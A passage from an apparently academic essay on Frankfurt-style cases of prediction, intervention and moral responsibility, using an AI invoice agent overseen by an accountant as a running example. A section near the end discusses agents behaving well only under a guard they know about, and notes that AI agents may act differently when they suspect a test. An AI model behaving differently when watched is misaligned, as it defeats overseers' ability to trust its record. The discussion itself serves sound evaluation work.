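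Ahmed also doubts that lacking a causal opportunity is always an excuse. He discusses an example by William MacAskill in which the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Someone takes both boxes and finds no wish. A causal decision theorist can say that the wish was never there, so leaving the gum would not have saved anyone. Ahmed thinks it is reasonable to blame this person for betting other people's lives that he could outwit the predictor.

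## Does an overseer who waits to intervene need a sure sign?

In Ahmed's cases, Black watches Jones's brain and acts only if a certain pattern appears. Frankfurt invented this kind of overseer to attack a principle about moral responsibility. The dispute that followed is also about prediction, because Black has to decide, before Jones has chosen, whether to act.

### Black and Jones

The principle of alternative possibilities is the claim that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, noted that almost everyone accepted it, including philosophers who agreed on little else about free will. He thought some of its appeal came from cases of coercion or hypnosis, where what leaves people no alternative also makes them act.

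A threat can be enough to make someone act without being the reason he acts. Suppose Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat terrifies him so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear, he is not responsible for the act. But suppose he would have given in to the threat, yet acts only on his earlier decision. The threat then played no part in why he acted, and Frankfurt saw no reason why it should excuse him. A critic could answer that this Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with an overseer.

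In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do A but prefers not to reveal this, so he will intervene only if he sees that Jones is about to decide on something else. Jones decides on A for his own reasons and does it, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt let his readers choose how Black would otherwise have made Jones decide on A and do it. They could pick a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain, whichever they would accept as leaving Jones no alternative.

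Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though Jones could not have done otherwise. If Frankfurt is right, the principle that people are morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise is false.

The case works only if Black can tell what Jones is going to decide. In a footnote, Frankfurt gave Black a prior sign, an event before the choice that shows the overseer what the choice will be. Jones has often chosen between the same two options, A and B. His face has always twitched when he was about to decide on A, and never when about to decide on B.

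### Stopping a choice or anticipating it

Black could also intervene without a sign. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin distinguishes two methods. A conditional intervener acts once the unwanted choice or action has begun, while a counterfactual intervener, like Frankfurt's Black, acts earlier, when a sign shows that the unwanted choice is coming.

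John Locke described a conditional intervener in the seventeenth century. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door, and the man wakes up and is happy to stay. If he had tried to leave, the lock would have stopped him. The lock does not forecast anything, and neither does a payment system that rejects every transfer to an unconfirmed account. A conditional intervener may be good at predicting people, but it does not rely on prediction, because it responds to the start of the thing it is there to stop. A counterfactual intervener has to act before there is an unwanted choice to detect, so it needs evidence about the future.

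Vihvelin argues that no conditional intervener can refute the principle, because Jones always remains free to begin choosing otherwise. This covers several later versions of the story. In David Blumenfeld's, from 1971, natural forces would stop Jones if he flushed deep red, but the flush is an effect of his deciding the wrong way. In Eleonore Stump's, a decision is a process in the brain that takes some time, and a device cuts in if the wrong process starts. Jones still controls whether it starts. (Whether so small an alternative could matter to his responsibility is a separate question.)

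Vihvelin argues that a counterfactual intervener leaves Jones his alternatives too, even if it never makes a mistake. She supports this with a story about a coin toss, which Kittle discusses. Every evening she bets on heads. Each morning her friend Black foresees how the coin would land. If it would land tails, he rigs it to land heads. Otherwise he leaves it alone and is asleep by the time of the toss. The coin always lands heads, but on the evenings when Black has left it alone, the toss is fair, with an even chance of tails. So the coin can land tails on those evenings, even though it never will. In the same way, Jones can choose otherwise whenever Black has left him alone.

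Fischer replied in 2008 that Frankfurt's Black, unlike the sleeping friend, stays on the scene until Jones has acted. He also argued that Jones cannot refrain from doing A, because if Jones were about to refrain, the sign would already have appeared, and if the sign had appeared, Black would have forced him to do A.

Vihvelin distrusts such chains of "if" statements. Cautious Sara would jump off a roof only if she had a parachute, and with a parachute she would not get hurt. But it does not follow that she would be unhurt if she jumped now, without one. Kittle answers that a chain of this kind fails only when its steps describe different situations. In his example of a chain that works, if his keys were missing this afternoon, his wife would have taken them by accident this morning, and in that case he could not have left the house. He thinks Fischer's argument is equally sound and applies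 even to the coin. If the coin landed tails after Black had left it alone, Black would have made a mistake, and in the story he cannot make one.

Kittle does not accept that Black must stay on the scene. In a deterministic world, a predictor like Laplace's demon could finish its work in the morning and leave. In another of Vihvelin's stories, Black knows hours in advance that Jones will agree to go for a walk but not for a bike ride, so he takes the day off.

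Vihvelin holds the physical state of the coin fixed and asks what could have happened next, while Kittle holds Black's perfect record fixed. The story stipulates both a genuine even chance and an infallible forecast, so each of them can appeal to part of it. An overseer who relies on evidence never faces this conflict, because no evidence from before a genuinely random toss can make its result certain. Vihvelin wonders whether Frankfurt's readers think of Black as a lucky guesser when they hold Jones responsible, and as someone who knows the future when they deny that Jones had an alternative.

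### The dilemma

Robert Kane turned this suspicion into an argument in 1985, and David Widerker and Carl Ginet published their own versions in the 1990s. *Defending Frankfurt* (Stoody, 2015) illustrates the steps with an example. The League of Nefarious Neuroscientists offers Congressman Jones a bribe to vote against a bill that would restrict their research. Black, who founded the League, has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones is going to accept the bribe on his own, his face twitches beforehand, and Black leaves the device off. If there is no twitch by a set time, Black switches on the device, which makes Jones accept. Jones twitches and accepts the bribe on his own.

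The objection has five steps.

1. Black must decide whether to use the device before Jones chooses, so he must rely on the twitch.
2. Either the twitch, or whatever it reveals about Jones's brain, guarantees that Jones will accept, or it does not.
3. If it does, the choice is already determined when Jones twitches, whether or not Black exists. Incompatibilists, the philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility, will deny that Jones is responsible. To insist that he is would beg the question, because it assumes that they are wrong.
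4. If it does not, Jones can still refuse the bribe after twitching, and Black has left the device off. Jones therefore has an alternative.
5. Either way, the example does not give incompatibilists a person who is clearly responsible and clearly has no alternative.

*The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* (Cain 2014) quotes a passage in which Kane presents this as a problem of timing. If Jones's choice is undetermined until it happens, Black cannot know it in advance. If Black waits to see it, he is too late to prevent it. If he acts early to be safe, he brings about the choice himself, and Jones is not responsible for it.

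A choice that is free in Kane's sense is settled only when the agent makes it. Black can forecast that choice, but he has no settled choice to read beforehand, as the accountant did with the invoice agent.

Frankfurt anticipated part of this in a footnote, where he wrote that the twitch does not require determinism in general. He thought that, on any plausible view, reaching a decision involves causally connected earlier and later phases, and the earlier ones need not be determined. Determinism would then hold only from the twitch to the decision. This does not satisfy Kane, who wants that very period to be undetermined.

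Ginet considers a case in which Jones was free until the sign occurred but could not avoid the act afterwards. According to Loutensock (2021), in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, Ginet asks whether Jones could have prevented the sign, knew how to prevent it, and knew that his act would be unavoidable once the sign occurred. If all three are true, Jones is responsible for letting the sign occur, which he could have avoided, so the principle survives. If any is false, Ginet thinks that calling Jones responsible begs the question.

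Loutensock objects that the third condition is too strict. A man with a drinking problem goes to a bar, not knowing that he will be unable to stop himself from drinking once he is there. He can still blame himself for the drinking, because he could have stayed away. This seems right, but it doesn't help Frankfurt, since the man had an alternative when he set out. Loutensock also suggests that Frankfurt could have Black intervene earlier as well, forcing the sign to occur if Jones were going to avoid it. Black would then need an earlier sign to predict whether Jones was going to avoid the later one, and the same dilemma applies to the earlier sign.

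### A sign that is right 95 percent of the time

Suppose the League offers bribes to 1,000 congressmen, each with his own device. Of the congressmen, 600 twitch and 400 do not. Of those who twitch, 95 percent take the bribe and 5 percent refuse it.

| | Number | What Black does | Accept unaided | Accept because of the device | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | 600 | Nothing | 570 | 0 | 30 |
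| No twitch | 400 | Switches the device on | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Black gets his way 970 times out of 1,000, but he has not guaranteed the outcome. Whenever he sees the twitch and leaves the device off, he runs a 5 percent risk of a refusal.

Frankfurt's argument concerns the 570 who accept unaided, because they seem responsible. If the 5 percent reflects real chance, each of them could still have refused after twitching. The 30 who did refuse were in the same position when Black decided whether to intervene. The only congressmen who clearly had no alternative are the 400 whom the device forced, and nobody would use them as examples of responsible people.

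A better sign makes Black's control more reliable, but it does not gradually take away the congressmen's alternatives. If the twitch were right 99.9 percent of the time, Black would lose fewer than one of the 600 on average, and each congressman could still refuse. Ahmed's prisoner has no serious opportunity to leave because he would have to guess which of 100 million settings opens the lock. A congressman only has to change his mind, however rarely people like him do so.

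Black could also look again. If a later sign revealed 28 of the 30 who were about to refuse, he would succeed 998 times. But some time must pass between his last look and the choice, and Black can't control what the congressman can still do in that time.

The 5 percent might instead reflect facts that the twitch does not indicate. Perhaps the brains of 570 congressmen had already determined that they would accept, and the brains of the other 30 that they would refuse. Black would still succeed 970 times, so he cannot tell from his record which description is right. On this second description the 570 may have had no alternative, but incompatibilists will no longer agree that they are responsible. A figure of 95 percent therefore does not avoid the dilemma, because either half of it could still apply.

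### Fischer's defence of the sure sign

In 2010 Fischer accepted that the sign might determine the choice and argued that this does not beg the question. In his example, the overseer, Black, wants Jones to vote for Obama rather than McCain. If Jones furrows his left eyebrow, he will choose Obama. He would have to furrow his right eyebrow before choosing McCain, and Black's device would then make him choose Obama instead. Jones furrows his left eyebrow, so Black does not intervene.

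Fischer does not begin by claiming that Jones is responsible. He argues as follows.

1. The deterministic link between the eyebrow and the choice, together with Black's readiness to act, makes Jones unable to choose McCain. We can say this without assuming that determinism alone removes alternatives.
2. The link and Black's readiness are irrelevant to whether Jones is responsible.
3. So a lack of alternatives is in itself irrelevant to responsibility.
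4. So if determinism does rule out responsibility, it is not simply because it removes alternatives.

Widerker and Goetz, in *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* (2012), reject the first step. They argue that the left eyebrow and the laws of nature entail that Jones will choose Obama, but not that he is unable to choose McCain, unless we add that nobody has any power over the past or the laws. With that addition, determinism removes everyone's alternatives even without Black. Black's certainty about the outcome is also irrelevant, because it does nothing to stop Jones. This objection is strong because in the actual case Black does nothing after seeing the left eyebrow, so it is hard to see what he contributes to Jones's inability.

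They also question the move to the third step, because an irrelevant fact can imply a relevant one. If Anna knows that Tom has an elderly mother, then he has one. Anna's knowledge is irrelevant to whether Tom ought to look after his mother, but his having one is highly relevant. Similarly, even if the link and Black's readiness have no bearing on Jones's responsibility, the lack of alternatives that follows from them might.

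### Guarding against a chancy outcome until the last moment

Cain attacks Kane's argument instead, by pointing out that "undetermined up to the moment it occurs" has two meanings. It could mean that the event is still open at each earlier moment, taken singly, or that the entire history before the event leaves it open. Kane's argument is sound if he means the entire history, but Cain says that this requires far more indeterminism than incompatibilists usually ask for. They normally need only the moment-by-moment kind, and an overseer can guarantee an event that is undetermined in that sense.

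To show this, Cain imagines a world that contains one atom. The atom moves at random but continuously, so it cannot jump from one place to another. A controller outside this world wants the atom to be at point P at noon. Its rule is that when less than 1/n of a second remains, the atom must be less than 1/n of a metre from P. With less than a tenth of a second left, the atom must be within ten centimetres, and with less than a hundredth left, within one centimetre. If the atom ever breaks the rule, the controller takes over and moves it to P.

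Suppose it never does. At every moment before noon, the atom could still have gone somewhere else, so nothing had determined that it would reach P. Yet it must be at P at noon, because its distance from P has shrunk to nothing and its path has no gaps. The controller never had a single sign that would have let him stop watching before noon. His guarantee came from the whole series of observations.

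The drift-diffusion model has the same structure, because its running total of evidence moves continuously. The outcome is open at every moment before the choice, even though the whole path up to the choice allows only one outcome. So Cain's distinction applies to a model that psychologists use, as well as to imaginary atoms.

Cain's example works only if the controller can react instantly. If he needs a hundredth of a second to act, he has to make his final check when the atom may be almost a centimetre from P, and an atom with no speed limit could then be anywhere by noon. The example refutes the claim that nobody could guarantee an undetermined event, but it does not show that Black could do so if his device takes time to work.

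Cain also finds a gap in Widerker's version of the dilemma. In Widerker's example, Jones blushes before deciding to kill Smith, and Black takes the blush as a sign that he need not act. The dilemma applies to any sign like this, which reassures Black at a particular moment. It does not automatically apply if Black watches only for a warning.

### A warning that need not be accurate

Derk Pereboom's best-known case uses such a warning. Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction he knows he has no right to. He is selfish enough that only a moral reason could stop him, and he cannot act on a moral reason unless he first gives it a certain level of attention. At that level, he could still decide either way. But a neuroscientist has installed a device that would make him decide to cheat as soon as he reached it. Joe never does, and he decides to cheat on his own.

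The sign in this case is necessary but not sufficient for the unwanted choice. No earlier event has to guarantee that Joe will cheat, because he could become attentive at any moment until he decides. The device still controls the outcome, because he cannot decide to be honest without setting it off. David Hunt has defended a similar case. Widerker and Goetz explain the idea with an example in which the necessary step is thinking about Vienna.

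A free person might not have to show any sign before choosing otherwise. Fischer, who likes these cases, concedes that many philosophers will insist that Jones could begin to choose McCain without first furrowing his right eyebrow, and that it is hard to prove them wrong. The assumption that a sign must come first is more plausible for Joe than for someone who has to think about Vienna, because people seldom turn down easy money without thinking of a reason. But a sign that usually comes first is not enough, because if one Joe in a thousand turned honest on a whim, the device would miss him.

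Joe also still has an alternative, because he could have paid more attention to morality. Pereboom's supporters reply that this alternative is the wrong kind to explain why Joe is responsible, so the dispute becomes one about responsibility rather than prediction. Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, argues that this case, a variation on it and a later case of Widerker's all fail to overturn the principle.

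### Cases without a sign

If every sign causes trouble, an overseer could try to do without one. In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, Mele and Robb (1998) offered an example in which the overseer, Black, doesn't need to know what Jones will do. They considered it immune to the objections of Widerker and Kane. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that runs alongside Jones's own deliberation, which is undetermined. Black's process will produce decision A at noon unless Jones's deliberation produces the same decision at that moment. The deliberation does so, and Black's process has no effect.

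It is hard to say what would have happened if the deliberation had produced B at noon. For the example to work, Black's process would have to override B at exactly noon, the instant Jones decided on it. If the process waited for B to begin, Jones would already have started to choose B, and Black would be a conditional intervener. If it disabled B in advance, it would have interfered with Jones's brain before he decided, and his deliberation could no longer have ended in B.

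Hunt's other proposal is to block the alternatives. Jones deliberates and chooses A without being pushed, but every other path his brain could have taken is closed. This resembles Locke's locked room, except that the barriers are inside Jones's brain. If the barriers let him start along another path before they stop him, he can begin to choose otherwise. If they block even the first step, only one course of events is possible, and critics say that this is just determinism. To leave open only the path Jones was going to take, whoever installed the barriers must also have known that path in advance or been extremely lucky.

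Black might also know what Jones would do without a sign or determinism. Fischer (1995), in *Libertarianism and Avoidability*, points out that Widerker's criticism depends on rejecting a view like Molina's about what free people would do. If Black had God's middle knowledge, he could leave Jones alone whenever Jones would freely choose A. But if Adams is right, there may be no facts about what Jones would freely choose, and nobody has suggested how an overseer inside the world could discover them.

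Stoody examines four families of cases that try to keep Jones's choice undetermined, including two parallel processes, blocked paths and necessary signs. He concludes that none of them is a counterexample to the principle, although he thinks the principle has little support for other reasons. Widerker changed his mind about the principle. In *A defense of Frankfurt-friendly libertarianism*, he defends an account of freedom and blame on which the principle is false but determinism would still excuse people. According to *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* (2015), he was persuaded largely by possible situations in which circumstances make an act unavoidable without helping to bring it about. So one can think that the dilemma defeats most stories about Black and still reject the principle, as Frankfurt does.

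### Controlling a choice without predicting it

These cases show that an overseer can control a choice that it cannot predict. The Black who waits for a twitch makes forecasts with 95 percent accuracy, and he fails in 30 of 1,000 cases. Pereboom's neuroscientist does not know whether Joe will cheat, and would not know even after seeing the warning, but the device cannot fail as long as Joe never decides to be honest without triggering it.

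In the drift-diffusion model with the values used earlier, the evidence starts at 1, and the agent chooses A if the evidence reaches 2 and B if it reaches 0. Since the evidence moves continuously, it must pass through 0.5 and then 0.1 before reaching 0. Black can pick either level as his warning and force A whenever the evidence falls that far.

| Black acts when the evidence falls to | Runs in which he acts | Of these, runs that would have ended in A anyway | Of these, runs that reach B first if he needs two seconds |
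|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 11% | 55% |

If Black can act instantly, either warning gives him a perfect guarantee. At 0.5, though, his forecast of B is hardly better than chance, and 46 percent of his interventions are unnecessary because the agent would have chosen A without him.

The warning at 0.1 is a much better forecast, with B following 89 percent of the time, but with a delay of two seconds it comes too late in more than half of the cases in which Black needs to use his device. The agent chooses B before he can stop it in about 17 percent of all runs, compared with about one run in 400 with the warning at 0.5. A slow overseer therefore does better with the less accurate sign, because it comes earlier.

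## Does being predicted or guarded remove responsibility?

Black predicts what Jones will choose and stands ready to change it. Prediction and control are separate, since a bookmaker can forecast that a runner will give up training without being able to make her do so, and a locked door can keep a man in a room even if nobody has predicted what he will do. Black's prediction and his readiness to intervene might each seem to excuse Jones, but for different reasons.

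### Predictable for good reasons

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that a free choice can be easy to predict. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so friends who know this can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant. They predict correctly because they know the reasons he acts on. He would not be any freer if he ordered wine one night in five for no reason.

According to List, an agent has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, it has alternative courses of action, and its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. The last condition means that the agent would not have acted as it did without the relevant belief or intention, and would have done the same in similar circumstances as long as it had that belief or intention. None of these conditions depends on whether anyone can predict the choice.

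The need for alternatives seems to conflict with determinism. List replies that one can describe a system at different levels. Suppose the invoice agent runs from a fixed seed and has just noticed the changed bank details. A complete low-level description includes the seed and every activation, and only one choice is consistent with it. A description of the agent's beliefs and goals includes only that it wants to pay suppliers on time and avoid fraud, and that it has noticed the change. Many low-level states fit this second description, and some lead to payment while others lead to a message to the supplier. Both choices are therefore possible given what the agent believes and wants. List argues that these possibilities are the ones that matter for free will, as long as the best way to explain the system is as an agent choosing between options.

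A thermostat and a chess program do not pass this test, because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. List thinks a more complex AI system might pass it, although he does not claim that any current system does. Passing would not be enough to make the system responsible for what it did, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. On this view, the invoice agent might choose freely and still not be a suitable target for blame.

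The restaurant example is hard to fit into this account because List's dislike of alcohol is part of any good description of his beliefs and goals. If that dislike makes his order certain, only one order is possible even at the level of beliefs and goals. His discussion of Martin Luther suggests an answer. Luther supposedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. In this sense, an alternative is something the agent could do if it preferred to, even if it prefers not to. This is plausible, but then the looseness of high-level descriptions does little to explain the most predictable choices.

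Incompatibilists will reject the appeal to levels. Shabo's *Agency without Avoidability* sets out their traditional argument, which combines the principle of alternative possibilities with the claim that nobody in a deterministic world could ever have done otherwise. Leaving the seed out of a description gives the agent no power over it. Similarly, a description of Locke's room that leaves out the lock is consistent with the man walking out, but he still can't. List could reply that when we explain what people do, we have to mention the locks that limit them but rarely the state of each neuron. An incompatibilist can accept this as a point about explanation and still deny that it gives anyone an alternative.

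This disagreement is about determinism, which a correct prediction does not require. When Black predicts with 95 percent accuracy that a congressman will take a bribe, an incompatibilist can still blame the congressman for taking it. If earlier events had made the choice inevitable, the incompatibilist would excuse him because of those events, whether or not anyone had used them to predict it. So both sides can agree that a correct prediction does not remove responsibility if it is kept from the agent.

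### Why the agent acted

Frankfurt argues that Jones is to blame despite the guard because Black played no part in why Jones acted. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons.

Frankfurt therefore looked for a principle to replace the one he had attacked. He considered excusing people who act *because* they could not have done otherwise, but thought this excused too many, since a person can do something both because he could not avoid it and because he really wanted to. His final version excuses people only when they act *only* because they could not have done otherwise. It would not excuse a soldier who could not have resisted an order to burn a farmhouse but burned it largely out of hatred for the farmer.

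Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, defends the more general claim that a fact doesn't affect a person's responsibility if it plays no part in the causal explanation of what the person did. He discusses an example that seems to conflict with this claim. John sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save her, and walks on because he can't be bothered. In one version he could have saved her, and in the other, sharks he doesn't know about would have eaten him before he reached her. The sharks don't explain why he walked on, yet he seems responsible for failing to save her only in the version without them.

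Fischer answers that John is to blame for not trying in either version, and that the sharks only change what else he is responsible for. This is a sensible limit on Frankfurt's conclusion, and it also applies to human guards. If the guard stays idle, Jones is still responsible for his choice, but he may not be responsible for a result that the guard would have brought about anyway.

Fischer also uses Black to argue that chance need not remove responsibility. In this version, Black sees that Jones is about to vote for Obama and tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Black will make Jones vote for Romney. It lands heads, and Jones votes for Obama just as he would have without Black. Jones's state of mind beforehand did not guarantee his vote, but he seems to have controlled it just as much. The example offers limited reassurance, because the chance lies in Black's coin, while people who worry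 about chancy choices usually have in mind chance within the deliberation itself.

### The alternative that Jones keeps

Even with Black watching, Jones could have shown the other sign. If he had, Black would have taken over, and Jones would not have made the choice on his own. Some defenders of the principle of alternative possibilities say that this "flicker of freedom" is the alternative that makes him responsible.

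Fischer answers that a flicker is too slight to make someone responsible. If the sign is a blush, Jones does not choose it and does not know that it would make any difference. It is hard to see how the mere possibility of an involuntary blush could make him responsible if he otherwise would not be.

Lockie thinks this misdescribes the alternative. Suppose an agent shoots a victim, and an overseer would have moved the agent's trigger finger if she had not been about to shoot. The victim dies either way, but the agent commits murder only if she shoots without the overseer's intervention. That is a large moral difference, however small the sign that would have alerted the overseer. Fischer's supporters can reply that the agent would have escaped blame by luck, because the overseer would have taken over before she had decided anything.

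Lockie has a better case against Widerker's later example. Jones has promised to visit his uncle in hospital before a dangerous operation. On the way he meets Mary, an old love who is in town for only a few hours. While he deliberates, a change in his brain makes him unable to decide to visit his uncle, though he doesn't know this and it doesn't affect his reasoning. He decides on his own to spend the afternoon with Mary. Lockie points out that Jones could still have reasoned his way towards keeping the promise until the fault in his brain stopped him. He would then have done all he could, and nobody would blame him.

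Jones could have done this for a good reason, unlike blushing, so Fischer's complaint does not apply. This shows that people in such stories often keep an alternative worth having, but not that we blame Jones because he had one. Most people would say he is to blame because he broke his promise for the sake of a pleasant afternoon.

Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez argue instead that nothing counts as an action unless the agent could have refrained from it. If Black had stepped in, Jones's body might have made the same movement, but that movement would not have been the act Jones performed. Shabo replies with a dilemma for incompatibilists who use this argument. If determined behaviour is unavoidable, then in a deterministic world nobody has ever done anything, which is very hard to believe. If it is avoidable, incompatibilists lose their reason for thinking determinism rules out responsibility.

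### What Jones caused and what Black would have caused

Part of the puzzle comes from a common test for causes, which asks whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, replaces this test with a causal model, a set of equations that show how each event depends on others. In his example, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. If Jones had not done so, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. The equations are

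Black manipulates Jones = Jones does not poison Smith

Jones shoots = Black manipulates Jones

Smith dies = Jones poisons Smith or Jones shoots.

| | Black manipulates Jones | Jones shoots | Smith dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones poisons Smith (what happened) | No | No | Yes |
| Jones does not poison Smith | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jones does not poison Smith, and Black stays idle | No | No | No |

The first two rows show why Jones seems to make no difference. The third row removes the poison but keeps Black idle, as he actually was, and Smith lives. By this test, the poison caused Smith's actual death. Beckers prefers a different definition of causation, which traces the route from act to outcome, but it gives the same answer. The poison was enough to kill Smith directly, whereas Black's route to the death runs through the manipulation and the gun, neither of which was used.

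Causing a death is not enough for responsibility, because people can cause harm they could not have foreseen. Beckers also requires the agent to believe that another act would have either made the outcome less likely or left it just as likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. Jones has never heard of Black and thinks Smith will live unless Jones poisons him, so Jones meets this condition and is responsible.

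The second clause matters if Jones knows about Black. He then believes that Smith will die either way, but that he can avoid being the one who poisons him. Beckers's definition still makes Jones responsible, though to a lesser degree. The degree is how much Jones thinks poisoning Smith raises the probability of death, plus a weight α times how much he thinks it raises the probability that he causes the death. If Jones has never heard of Black, both increases are 1 and the total is 1 + α. If he is certain that Black will act, the first increase is 0 and the total is α. A guard can therefore reduce an agent's responsibility by changing what the agent believes, even if the guard never intervenes.

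Beckers intends his definition of responsibility for AI systems, and he treats any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under the system's control. The invoice agent could then be responsible for a payment in his sense, while List would still ask whether it is capable of moral thought. The two views are compatible because Beckers defines responsibility by whose act produced a result, and leaves open whether it makes sense to blame the one who acted.

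### A guard over everyone

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, extended Frankfurt's story to all of humanity. They imagined a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It prevents only grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, so people remain free to steal small things or cheat on their taxes. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, or has just decided to, the machine makes that person decide against it or forget the idea.

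The machine can wait until just after a person makes a decision, so it can work as a conditional intervener without forecasting the decision or relying on a prior sign of it. The drawback is that people can still decide to commit murder, if only for an instant.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, hold that someone who decides to do the right thing without the machine's help deserves as much praise as ever. John Harris had compared such a person to a man who is not free to leave a room because, unknown to him, it is locked. They reply that the man still stays freely. If he could check the door but didn't bother because he wanted to stay, it would be odd if whether he stayed freely depended on a lock he had freely chosen not to check.

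This is a good defence of people who would never have tried to kill, but it does less for those the machine has stopped. The machine changed their minds, so they deserve no credit for the change. Since they don't notice the intervention, they may believe that their conscience stopped them. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone whose freedom of action has been restricted in this way might keep the same immoral motives. Persson and Savulescu do not count such interventions as moral enhancement either, because the interventions leave people's motivation unchanged.

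A guard can be objectionable even if it does not remove responsibility. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether something could count as moral enhancement if it denies people the chance to choose to try to be good. In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow argues that the God Machine would make people unfree even if it never intervened, because whoever controlled it would have power over them. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases, but they would have the machine stop the assembly from ever permitting murder or torture. They accept that some freedom would be lost but think sparing the victims is worth it. This does not answer Sparrow's objection, because his concern is who holds the power, and a machine controlled by the wrong people would spare few victims.

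### Punishment in advance

If an overseer can foresee a crime and the criminal will be responsible for it, why wait to punish it? The philosopher Christopher New raised this question in 1992 with a story that Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells. Algy is going to break the speed limit at 10:31 tomorrow. He radios Ben, a policeman, and offers to pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket now. If Ben waits until after the offence, Algy will flee the country. Ben writes a ticket with tomorrow's date, collects a cheque from Algy's wife and cashes it. The next morning, Algy speeds as promised.

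New concluded that a lack of knowledge, rather than any moral rule, may be what stops us from punishing people in advance. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), fining Algy before he speeds seems acceptable because Ben knows beyond reasonable doubt that he will, the standard courts use for past crimes. The obvious objection is that Algy is still innocent when he pays. Lake (2010) explains in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* that New would call this objection a baseless bias about time.

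Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994, and in 2007 he turned the case into an argument against compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible in a deterministic world. *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism* (Beebee 2008) summarises the argument as follows. Suppose that determinism is true and we can predict everything. We know that someone will commit a crime next week, of their own free will, and will deserve punishment for it. We don't need to wait in case they change their mind, because we know they won't. Smilansky's *Determinism and prepunishment* concludes that compatibilists have no principled way to resist punishing people in advance. People who reject determinism can insist on waiting because the choice is still open.

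A compatibilist who agrees with List could answer that the choice is open in the sense that matters until the person makes it, however well we can predict it. But this does not explain why we should wait for someone to use an alternative we know they will not use. Wringe (2012), in *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, offers a more convincing reason. He draws on a theory that punishment is a way of communicating with offenders about what they have done, and before the crime they have done nothing to answer for. This reason holds whether or not determinism is true.

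Wringe's reply also helps explain why Algy's fine seems harmless. Algy has agreed to pay, and the payment is more like buying a permit than being condemned. *Retributivism and Prepunishment* notes his agreement as a complication but sets it aside. The case looks much worse if Ben jails Algy, despite his protests, for a murder Algy has not yet committed.

Punishing people based on near-certain forecasts has further problems. If the forecasts are right 99 percent of the time and the police punish 1,000 people, about ten of them would not have committed a crime. Courts also convict innocent people, but the police could avoid these mistakes by waiting to see whether the crime happens, an option courts don't have. Punished people also learn what the police predicted, which may change what they do. Someone who has already served the sentence has less reason to hold back, so the punishment may help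 make the forecast true. And if the police are sure enough to punish a murderer in advance, they can usually prevent the murder, and then there is no crime to punish.

A forecast can justify a precaution with much less certainty than it would need to justify a punishment, if it could ever justify punishment. If the accountant freezes a payment because the agent has a 0.7 chance of making it wrongly, the accountant is not accusing the agent of anything. The freeze is justified if the expected loss from a wrong payment is greater than the cost of the delay.

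### What good conduct under a guard shows

Frankfurt's reasoning suggests that if an agent does not know about the guard and the guard never acts, the agent's good conduct must come from its own reasons, or at least from something other than fear of the guard. If the agent does know, the guard may be part of the explanation. Frankfurt admitted that when someone threatens Jones to make him do what he has already decided to do, it is very hard to know whether the threat moved him.

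We can calculate the difference in an example. Suppose the company thinks its new agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent writes to the supplier for 99 percent of doubtful invoices, whether or not it knows of a guard. A careless agent does so for 40 percent when it thinks nobody will check, and for 95 percent when it knows that the accountant will freeze wrong payments. If we treat the agent's choices as independent, the table shows how confident the company should be that the agent is careful if it writes to the supplier every time.

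| Doubtful invoices handled well | Agent does not know of the guard | Agent knows of the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 51% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 70% |

Under the known guard, the company would need about 110 good choices to learn as much as it learns from five under the unknown one. An agent that merely suspects a guard may behave like one that knows, which makes its record harder to interpret. (Researchers who test AI agents face this problem when an agent suspects that it is in a test.)

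The company also needs to know how often the guard acted. Of the 1,000 congressmen whom the League bribed, 970 accepted, 400 of them because of Black's device. Someone who saw only the results would conclude that nearly all congressmen are corrupt. Similarly, unless the God Machine kept a log, an observer could learn little about people from the absence of murders. The company should also keep in the agent's record the cases in which the guard stepped in. If the accountant had to stop the agent on 30 invoices out of 100, the agent would not be careful even if it handled the other 70 perfectly.

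The right test depends on how the company plans to use the agent. If it intends to remove the guard later, it needs to know what the agent does when the agent believes nobody will step in. If the guard will stay and the agent will always know about it, the agent's record under a guard it knows about is more useful, because it comes from the conditions in which the agent will work.

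## How early can human choices be predicted?

Researchers can't rerun a person from the same starting point, as a company can with an AI agent, so they record brain activity while a person makes the same simple choice many times. Most of these choices hardly matter, such as when to move a hand or which of two buttons to press.

### Signals before a decision

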